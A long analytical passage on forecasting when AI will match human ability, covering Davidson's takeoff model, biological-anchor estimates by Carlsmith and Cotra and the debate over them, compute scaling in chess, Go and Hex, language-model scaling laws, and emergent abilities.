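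One of Davidson's examples shows why the last stage could be so fast. In it, 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 years of work. He assumes that doublings are a hundred times harder by the time AI matches people, so each then takes 4 million years of work. A developer that had just trained such an AI, with 10³² operations over four months, could use a tenth of the same computers to run about 100 million copies. If the copies could divide the work perfectly, they would finish a doubling in about two weeks, though Davidson allows about a month.

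They could not share it out perfectly, since some experiments take months and some tasks may still need people. Davidson borrowed a formula from economics to allow for this. In a simplified version, if AI does a share s of the research tasks at A times the human speed, and people do the rest at the old speed, research as a whole goes at

R = (s·A^ρ + 1 − s)^(1/ρ)

times its old pace. The number ρ measures how easily progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another, and Davidson's central value was −0.5. Even if AI is infinitely fast at its share, the speed-up cannot then exceed 1/(1 − s)². That limit is 1.6 when AI does 20% of the tasks, 4 when it does half, and 100 when it does 90%. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, when people have little left to do.

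The feedback may matter less to Davidson's three-year estimate than it seems. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, as the estimates for recent models suggest, it grows 10,000-fold in 2.7 years without any help from AI. Steady doubling would then give nearly the same answer as his model, provided that 10,000-fold is the right figure. He based that figure on loose comparisons, such as the gap between successive language models, and his approach assumes that ability rises with effective compute. Yudkowsky expects a new kind of AI that needs far less effective compute, which would make the calculation irrelevant.

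### Evidence from 2026

By 2026 AI was doing enough of the work at the leading companies that the feedback could in principle be measured. Google DeepMind published figures in October, which Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of AI capability kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

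Davidson's formula makes this less surprising. If AI did 12% of research tasks alone and instantly but didn't help with the rest, research would go at most 1.3 times as fast. Code changes are a crude stand-in for research tasks, and AI clearly does help with the other 88%. But a company can have AI write most of its code long before AI does most of its research.

In an interview on 29 November, reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. By this he meant AI helping to build its successors. This may be a reversal within two months, since the laboratory had released several models in between, but both statements could also be true of the same period. If discoveries are getting harder, the laboratory could need AI's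 help just to keep its old pace, and the index would still rise in a straight line. Kavukcuoglu was also promoting his company's products, and the October figures are better evidence because they include a measurement.

Steady growth in an index over a year or two could not rule out feedback anyway. Suppose AI's capability takes twelve months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Three doublings then take 32.5 months instead of 36, a difference that a noisy index might easily hide. But if the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would occur within ten years of the start.

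None of this yet meets Christiano's condition that AI double the pace of the whole field, at least by Google DeepMind's October measurements. On 27 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had recently shortened his own timelines, published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which one of the main subjects was how soon AI will meet that condition. Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, but his median date for full automation was still 2040.

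These forecasts are of different events, but full automation would presumably follow soon after such an explosion. If so, Erdil's numbers imply a chance of about 10% a year until 2029, falling to about 4% a year from then to 2040. That drop fits the slowdown in compute he expects.

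## The brain's computing power as a finish line, 2020 to 2026

Predicting when AI will arrive from the growth rate of computing power also requires knowing how much computing power is enough. Moravec, Kurzweil and Drum all based that figure on the human brain, with estimates from 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy again estimated how much computing power it takes to do what a brain does. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his answer to estimate how much it would take to train an AI that could change the world.

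### Enough to do a brain's work

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, looks for an amount of computing power that would be enough to match the human brain. Such an amount is easier to find than the minimum. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is made of steel. An engineer can work out a number of bricks that would do the same job, though fewer might also be enough. It makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to.

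Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods, relying most on counting the signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. A simple model of what one signal does to the next neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case it leaves something out. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought the computation for learning and the brain's slower chemical signals would probably fit within the same range, but some neuroscientists disagree. One very detailed model of a single neuron would imply 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

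The other methods gave looser results. Moravec's approach of scaling up from the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵, depending on whether one scales by weight, neurons, synapses or energy. But the retina anticipates motion and adapts to light as well as detecting edges and movement, and newer neural networks that predict its output imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. A third method starts from the energy it takes to erase information. On the brain's 20 watts, an ideal computer could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. Carlsmith covered only briefly the fourth method, which compares how fast brains and computers move information around.

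He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹ at under 10%. The table shows how much longer it takes to reach the higher figures than to reach 10¹³, using Drum's doubling time and the recent doubling time for the training compute of leading language models.

| If enough is | Doublings beyond 10¹³ | Extra wait at 18 months each | Extra wait at 5.2 months each |
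|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 6.6 | 10 years | 3 years |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 13.3 | 20 years | 6 years |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 26.6 | 40 years | 12 years |

At Drum's pace, a ten-thousandfold uncertainty about the brain's computing power therefore means a twenty-year uncertainty about when computers will match it. If his lake held 10¹³ ounces of water, it would have filled in mid-2004. At 10¹⁵ ounces it would have filled in mid-2013, soon after his article appeared, and at 10¹⁷ in 2024.

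Supercomputers had reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 2008. By 2020 the largest, Japan's Fugaku, ran at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's main range, but nobody had a program for it that could do a person's work. Carlsmith's explanation was that developers need far more computation to train a system than to run it. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go from about five million games. He added that training produces software nobody knows how to write by hand, so a forecast of training compute covers part of the software problem that Muehlhauser had raised against Drum.

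### Enough to train one

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made that forecast. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked when a developer could afford to train such a system as a single large model. Her main calculation multiplies three things:

training compute = F × H × KP^α

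1. F is the cost of running the model for one "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in a second. Cotra used 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, to allow for the crudeness of existing designs.
2. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. From the proportions of existing networks, she put it at about 3 × 10¹⁴, a little below the number of synapses in the brain.
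3. KP^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. K and α come from experiments with smaller models, and α was about 0.8.
4. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must work before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse.

If the model needs 3 × 10¹⁴ examples, training takes about 10³² operations with a horizon of 30 seconds and about 10³⁸ with a horizon of a year. Cotra called the horizon, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. A model can learn to finish a line of code or answer a customer from very short examples. But evolution shaped some human abilities through results that took years to appear, and a model might have to learn those from similarly delayed results.

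This formula also magnifies errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power. P increases with F, so the training compute rises with F to the power 1.8. If the brain needs ten times the FLOP/s that Carlsmith estimated, training needs about 63 times the compute.

Cotra split this calculation into three anchors by horizon length and added three cruder comparisons with biology. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists her median for each of the six and the weight she gave it.

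| Anchor | What it counts | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | examples of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
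| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. The lifetime anchor covers 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, which at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives only 10²⁴ operations. She raised that figure because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because developers were already training models near that scale and none had been transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm and that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. Going from the raised lifetime figure to the evolution figure takes 43 doublings, or 65 years at Drum's pace.

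Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford the required compute. She assumed that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise sharply until 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's output. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year after 2025. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She rounded her median to 2050.

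In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her forecast for transformative AI earlier, to a 35% chance by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She did so mainly because she now thought that an AI able to do most of the work of AI research would be enough to reach the finish line, since it could quickly build the rest. Such an AI would not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so short horizons became more plausible. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion published in late 2023, her median estimate was that 99% of fully remote jobs could be automated in another 13 years, or by about 2036.

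In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been training large models on too little text, and that the number of examples should grow in proportion to P, faster than Cotra had assumed. Developers could now get better models from the same compute. But Cotra's formula bases the model's size on the brain, so more examples mean more compute and a later date. A commenter on her update objected that learning a more efficient way to train AI surely can't delay it. Another replied that it depends on what one holds fixed. The finding raises the compute needed to train a model of a given size but lowers the compute needed to reach a given quality. People care about quality, so the objection seems right to that extent, and a forecast based on brain-sized models can give a later date even though training has improved.

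### "The Trick That Never Works"

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (Yudkowsky, 2021) rejected the whole approach. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) Yudkowsky argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. The brain also runs on 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI for the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

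On this view, the compute needed depends on the method. A search as blind as evolution might need 10⁴¹ operations, while a very good method might need less than a home computer can do, and in 2020 nobody knew what the method would be. New methods also arrive unpredictably. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 summary of the dispute on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists several earlier changes of method, from hand-written logical rules to Deep Blue's search through chess moves to deep learning. A forecast of when computers could run logical rules at the scale of a brain would not have predicted when AI would arrive.

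Yudkowsky's one conclusion about dates was that Cotra's median estimate of 2050 was too late. He argued that if existing methods would take thirty years to lead to AI, researchers would probably find a better one first. He also noted that her estimate fit Platt's law, an old joke that forecasts always put AI thirty years away.

Yudkowsky's first example was Moravec, who he said had predicted in the 1988 book *Mind Children* that AI would arrive in about 2010. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano called this uncharitable and probably a misreading. He thought Yudkowsky had in mind a passage saying that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would be by 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, found that Moravec expected "human equivalence in 40 years" in the book, or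 about 2028. The writer Gwern Branwen added that Moravec treated hardware as something researchers need before the real work can start. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have improved his argument by 1998, after watching his earlier prediction become less likely.

Moravec's critics have the weaker case about his book. In the passage at issue, he predicts a supercomputer with the brain's computing power by 2010, but doesn't predict that AI will run on it. Yudkowsky would have done better to cite the 1976 essays, in which Moravec did expect machines to equal people within about a decade. But this correction only slightly weakens Yudkowsky's argument. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure for the brain on schedule and AI didn't follow, as one would expect if the date of brain-equivalent hardware can't be used to predict when AI will arrive.

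Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, gave the best reply on the main question. He argued that over the history of AI, computing power has grown by many factors of ten and the number of researchers by only a few. Because computing power has changed so much more than anything else, it deserves the most attention in a forecast, even if it doesn't settle the date. Much of the progress in software also consists of learning to use the new hardware.

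The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy doubted this. She asked whether any amount of compute would let a chatbot from the 1960s compete with GPT-3. Christiano had compared the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship with a modern one. A modern program could have won that tournament with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more for matching the 1995 result. But software mattered far more for reaching the standard of 2015, because nobody could bring the 1995 program up to that level just by running it on faster machines. Compute is a good guide while a method still improves with more of it, but forecasters don't know in advance when a method will stop improving.

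Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, argues in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerns assumptions Cotra's report explicitly avoids. He explained the report's purpose in the title of another essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Training one enormous model is a brute-force route to AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is roughly the latest date AI would arrive, and a cleverer route would only be quicker. This defends the method well, but it is a weaker defence of Cotra's 2050 estimate, which she presented, and many readers understood, as the date by which AI had an even chance of arriving.

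### The 2026 review

By February 2026 that number looked far too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander concludes that Cotra got most of the structure right but one parameter badly wrong. She expected better methods to make compute about 30% more effective each year, but the gain was about 200%, according to Epoch AI's data. Her estimates for spending and the price of compute were close. She also left out the growing length of training runs, which made a smaller difference.

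Cotra had relied on the one recent study she knew of, which found that the compute needed to match the image-recognition network AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Later work found that the measured pace varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this parameter than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned that admission at the time, in passing, while criticising her use of Moore's law.

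Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020, and Cotra's central anchors are about 10¹² times higher. The table shows roughly how long it would take to close that gap at each growth rate.

| Growth in effective compute | Per year | Time for twelve factors of ten | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates after 2025 | 2.5× | 31 years | 2051 |
| the same, with methods improving as fast as for AlexNet | 3.1× | 24 years | 2044 |
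| the same, with methods improving threefold a year | 5.6× | 16 years | 2036 |
| all the rates in Alexander's review | 10.7× | 12 years | 2032 |
| fivefold growth in compute, sixfold in methods | 30× | 8 years | 2028 |

The first row almost reproduces Cotra's median. Correcting only how fast methods improve makes the date about 15 years earlier, and the other corrections take off another four or five. The last row uses the estimates for recent models, including the sixfold one from Ho and colleagues. Alexander says Cotra expected growth of 3.6-fold a year. That is higher than the rate in the first row, perhaps because it includes the jump in spending she expected before 2025.

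He also reports that the corrected rates move Davidson's later model, which builds on Cotra's, to 2030. In his source, John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* from 2025, faster growth alone moved the date for full automation only from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also lowered the finish line from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², by guessing that the AI of 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and working upwards from there. The growth rate was therefore only part of the error, and the rest depends on a guess about the finish line that nobody can check until AI crosses it.

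For the same reason, Alexander's claim that Cotra's anchors fit well is premature. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. Methods had improved for five years, so matching it with the methods of 2020 would have taken between 10²⁹ and 4 × 10³⁰ operations. That is above the lifetime anchor but thousands of times below the medium-horizon one. By late 2026, AI systems of roughly this scale were proving new theorems and writing most of their developers' code. Unless the remaining abilities need much more computing power, Cotra's central finish line for mental work was also too high.

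*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, takes Yudkowsky's side. It argues that rough estimates work when each step is off by a factor of two or so, because errors in different directions partly cancel. They fail when one step has no connection to the answer, and the post gives the nematodes as an example. The post also argues that a new method of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind arrived around 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering. GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the last. Alexander considers the change to longer reasoning too small to count. It was smaller than the move to deep learning, but it brought large gains that a forecast of training compute would have missed.

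Some readers suspected Cotra of fitting her assumptions to a date she already had in mind. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten suggested that if she had put in faster progress, she would have adjusted something else until the answer sounded reasonable again. Alexander answered that she had only one study to go on, and that her date would have been too late even without her adjustment. The second row of the table, which gives 2044, supports his second point. The commenter's best evidence is that Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022 for several reasons she could have thought of in 2020. That shows how much freedom the method leaves a forecaster, even an entirely honest one.

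### A number, a range or a moving target

Carlsmith's work shows that we don't know how much computing power marks human level. Even for running a brain, the plausible figures span a factor of 10,000, and for training one they span much more. If the figure were known, Drum's argument would work as he told it, and only the doubling time would be in question.

A range weakens the argument less than one might expect. People on the shore of a lake of unknown size still can't infer from an empty-looking bed that it will take long to fill. They can only predict the date less precisely, and the uncertainty is smaller when the water rises quickly. Cotra's short and long horizons differ by a factor of 100,000, which takes 13 years to cover at her growth rates but only five at those in the 2026 review.

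But the range also moves, because better methods lower the compute required. If they do so at a steady rate, a forecaster can allow for this by counting in effective compute, as Cotra did. That approach needs an estimate of how efficient AI methods were at a particular date. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on a problem that the commenter David Schneider-Joseph noticed in Cotra's estimate. Cotra judged AI methods to be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. If the figure described the methods of 2010, then by 2020 the compute required had already fallen 16-fold at Cotra's rate of progress, or 59,000-fold if methods improved threefold a year.

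The rate isn't a single number either. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses methods that save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Because of these methods, nobody can say exactly how many operations it would take to match a modern model using 2020 algorithms.

Kokotajlo and colleagues no longer use the brain's computing power as a finish line. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) praises the record of Moravec and Kurzweil but sets its own finish line by extrapolating AI's test results, as does *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Tests at least measure what AI can do, so nobody has to guess what AI could achieve with the brain's computing power.

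Unpredictable changes in the amount of compute AI requires mostly undermine Drum's timetable and barely affect his warning. Researchers rarely forget a good method, so the requirement almost always falls. If today's methods would work at some scale, an estimate based on them gives a latest date, as Karnofsky said, and any surprise brings AI sooner. If they would not work at any scale, there is no latest date, and we can't predict when AI will arrive from how much computing power we have.

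## How ability responds to more computing power

In Drum's lake, doubling the water doubles the depth, and a lake with a thousandth of its water is almost empty. His argument applies to AI only if ability rises with computing power in a similar way. Board games provide the longest record for testing this, because programmers have measured their machines against rated human players for more than half a century.

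### Chess, Go and Hex

The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64%, and one rated 400 points above can expect 91%. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. Computing power grew by 38% a year, and ratings rose by about 38 points a year. Each doubling of computing power went with 73 more points, enough to expect a score of 60% against the older machine.

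A chess program chooses a move by examining the positions that could follow. If each player always had ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead would mean examining 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead would mean examining a million. Each further move requires ten times as much computing power, so exponential growth in computing power extends the search by only a fixed number of moves each decade.

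The figure of 73 overstates the effect of hardware, because programmers also improved their methods over the same period. Running a single program at different speeds separates the two effects. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, describes tests from the 1970s in which the chess machine Belle played versions of itself that searched less deeply. One more level of search takes about six times the speed and added about 200 points to Belle's rating, but the gains shrank once the rating passed 2,000. Gains also shrank in later tests of a stronger program, Houdini 3. Letting it examine about 4,000 positions per move instead of 2,000 raised its rating by 303 points, while going from two million to four million raised it by only 79.

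A fixed program gains less from each successive doubling of computing power. Ratings probably kept rising in a straight line because programmers kept writing programs that made better use of faster machines.

Each doubling of computing power improved Go programs about as much as chess programs, but computing power explains only 49% of the variation in Go programs' ratings, compared with 88% in chess. Methods mattered more in Go than in chess, especially a new search method introduced in 2006. Go also needs far more computing power, since a game can be in about 130,000 positions after one move each, compared with 400 in chess. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

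In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. It took about twenty. A factor of 7,500 is only 13 doublings, and the computing power of Go programs doubled about once a year. Hut made the mistake Drum warned about, although the ratings themselves did not grow the way the water in the lake did.

The cleanest experiment used Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. A network with twice the training compute of its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. Jones notes that the result would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won.

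| Game | What varied | Rating points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | programs and computers, 1957 to 2019 | 73 |
| Chess | speed of Belle, below a rating of 2,000 | 77 |
| Chess | Deep Blue team's estimate when planning its hardware | 60 |
| Chess | positions searched by Houdini 3 | 303, falling to 79 |
| Go | programs and computers since 1990 | 74 |
| Go | speed of two programs in 2008 | about 100, falling |
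| Hex | training compute | about 150 |

An even rise in ratings means that each doubling of computing power multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) makes this point and finds the same pattern in two more games, Connect Four and Pentago. Rating points may not measure ability evenly, but people noticed the machines improving through their ratings.

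### How long the crossing took

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that computers took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human. A 1957 program had a rating of about 800, and in 2006 Rybka reached 2,902, higher than any person had achieved. The 1957 rating is uncertain because it comes from a chart by Moravec that gives no sources. If the end point is Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the crossing took 40 years. In Go, it took more than 30 years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that programs were already better than human beginners by 1987, and AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in 2017.

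The chess crossing covers 2,100 rating points, or 29 doublings of computing power at 73 points each, while Drum's lake goes from a thousandth full to full in ten doublings. The climb in chess was also smooth. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the most notable jump in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018 equaled four years of ordinary progress.

A machine with a thousandth of Deep Blue's computing power would still play chess well, although Drum thought a thousandth of a brain's computing power was a bit of a joke. Cutting a chess program's computing power to a thousandth lowers its rating by about 730 points. If Deep Blue played at about Kasparov's level of 2,850, the weaker machine would play at about 2,120. That is just short of professional standard, which starts at around 2,200, and the machine would score about 97% against the average player, who is rated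 around 1,500.

Thompson and colleagues found the same relationship outside games. The US weather service's three-day temperature forecasts were off by an average of 5.8 °F in 1972 and 3.0 °F in 2017. Its computing power grew by 48% a year, or about 50-million-fold over those 45 years. Each tenfold increase cut the error by a third of a degree, which accounts for about 2.5 degrees of the 2.8-degree improvement. Protein-structure prediction and the search for oil showed a similar pattern, though the protein result is based on only five programs.

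In all these cases ability rises by a fixed amount, b, each time computing power doubles. If computing power doubles every T years, ability after t years is

A = A₀ + b × t/T

which is a straight line. The last ten doublings before human level add no more than the first ten did. Anyone who watches from the beginning sees machines go from hopeless to poor to average, and can estimate the date of the crossing from the slope, as a few people did quite accurately for chess. On this rule, seventy years without visible progress would be good evidence that AI was far off, which is the inference Drum rejected.

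In the Hex experiments, however, a network played no better than random until it had a minimum amount of training, and that minimum rose fourfold with each increase in board size. Someone who started with small networks on a large board and scaled up would have seen no progress at first, then steady improvement.

### Scaling laws for language models

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 13.5% would have a loss of 2, and a perfect model would have a loss of 0.

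Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss L depends on training compute C as

L = (K/C)^0.05

where K is a constant. The relationship held over eight factors of ten in compute, and details such as the depth of the network hardly mattered.

With an exponent of 0.05, doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, a fall of about 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Those 20 doublings would take thirty years at Drum's pace, and almost nine even if compute grew fivefold a year.

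The gains also shrink in absolute terms. If the first million-fold increase in computing power, or about twenty doublings, cuts the loss from 4 to 2, the second cuts it from 2 to 1. Half of all possible improvement therefore comes from the first twenty doublings, whereas nearly all the water in the lake arrives at the end.

Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) showed that such models needed more text, and tested this finding with a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. Chinchilla was a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and was trained on four times as much text. It used the same compute as Gopher and did clearly better.

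The researchers also added a floor to the formula. Some of the loss comes from the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove, and they estimated this part at 1.69. The rest falls as compute grows, with an exponent of about 0.154. Doubling the compute removes 10% of this avoidable loss, and halving it takes about 90 times as much compute. The two formulas describe similar measurements, although a factor of 90 sounds much more encouraging than a million.

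Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, reviewed the exponents published since 2020 for how loss falls with compute. Nearly all are close to 0.05 when the formula has no minimum loss, including one they calculated from Chinchilla's data. The loss of their own models fits a curve that falls quickly at first and then more slowly, with an exponent of 0.03. At that slower rate, halving the loss would take about ten billion times the compute.

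The height of the floor is still unclear. The same measurements by Ferbach and colleagues fit one formula with a floor of 1.04 and another with a floor of 0.11. The choice makes little difference in the near future, because both formulas give a loss of about 1.6 when extended to the 5 × 10²⁶ operations of Grok 4, 600,000 times as many as in the largest experiment. Their predictions would differ seriously only at amounts of compute nobody can afford. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats scaling laws as local descriptions whose slopes can differ between settings.

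Better training methods seem to shift the whole curve without changing its slope. Ferbach and colleagues' method uses up to 40% less compute than the standard method but has the same long-run exponent. This supports counting better methods as additional compute.

By 2026, developers were no longer aiming only for the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the Chinchilla result implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, but many developers train smaller models on far more text because they are cheaper to run. Reinforcement learning has also weakened the relationship between loss and ability, as it did for Anthropic's three versions of Claude Sonnet.

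In the formula Ho and colleagues used for test scores, ability also rises with the logarithm of compute, so exponential growth in compute again produces steady progress. That progress can still be quick. Epoch AI points out that the best models gain as much on that scale in a year as the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

### How small gains add up to a jump

A small fall in loss can greatly raise the probability a model gives to a useful piece of text, because the text contains many tokens and the gains on each token multiply. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) states that if the loss per word falls by ΔL, the probability of a text of n words is multiplied by e^(nΔL). If the loss is 2 and a doubling of compute lowers it by 3.4%, or 0.068, the probability of a 100-word passage rises by a factor of e^6.8, or about 900.

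Many abilities seemed to appear all at once. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, where they called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved steeply. On a test of exam questions from 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer scored at about chance level, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored far higher.

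In a 2023 reply, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring rule creates the jump. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two rules, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct choice first. When they gave GPT-3's arithmetic partial credit for nearly correct answers, its scores improved smoothly with model size. By choosing a strict enough rule, they also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly.

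Suppose an answer takes 50 steps and a single mistake spoils it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time gets the whole answer right 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it gets the whole answer right 60% of the time. In the table, each tenfold increase in compute is assumed to halve the errors.

| Compute | Single steps right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | practically none |
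| 10 | 80% | 1 in 70,000 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 28% |
| 100,000 | 98.75% | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.4% | 73% |

Accuracy on single steps rises fastest at the top of the table, by 20 points, and improves slowly after that. Accuracy on whole answers barely changes for three rows, then makes most of its gains in the next three. It rises from 1% to 50% in about nine doublings of compute, while the lake takes nearly six to go from 1% full to half full. So Drum's pattern can reappear even when ability at each step improves more slowly with each doubling, provided that a task needs many steps in a row.

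How abrupt the rise looks depends on how fast errors are assumed to fall as computing power grows. If errors fell as slowly as the loss does, with an exponent of 0.05, the same improvement would take more than fifty doublings of computing power and would not look sudden. GPT-3's arithmetic improved much faster than that. The rate varies from task to task, and there is no general rule for it.

### Where the scoring-rule reply holds

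Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a jump in a score does not show that anything abrupt happened inside the model. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on several of these tasks was falling while the scores stayed at chance. Small models may also have a little of the ability that a short test fails to detect. A model that gets 0.5% of answers right will get none right on a 100-question test about 61% of the time. On a test of 10,000 questions it would get about 50 right, enough to begin plotting how the ability changes with computing power.

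But the strict rule is often the one people care about. A payroll program that gets 90% of its steps right pays the wrong wages, and a proof with one false step is invalid. Partial credit for nearly correct digits helps a researcher see whether a model is improving, but it doesn't help a customer who needs the correct sum. For that customer, the ability is absent at 90% accuracy and mostly present at 99%. The jump comes from the task itself, so scoring it differently does not make the effect on jobs or safety more gradual.

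The 50-step calculation also leaves out any checking by the model. Suppose a model still makes mistakes in 10% of its steps but learns to find and correct four out of five of them. Then only 2% of steps stay wrong, and the model gets 36% of whole answers right instead of 0.5%, about seventy times as many, even though its first attempts are no better. Models that reason at length before answering do some of this checking. A forecast based on first attempts would miss such a change, so Wei and colleagues' worry about unpredictability is still justified here.

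### Predicting the rise in advance

If the jump comes from many small improvements, a developer should be able to predict it by measuring them. OpenAI did some of this for GPT-4 in 2023, accurately predicting the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. For this it averaged the logarithm of the success rate, which improves visibly even while the rate itself is close to zero.

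Jones could predict results on large Hex boards from results on small ones, and the predictions became more accurate with each additional board size. Hex has simple rules and a known best level of play, so it is probably one of the easiest cases for such predictions.

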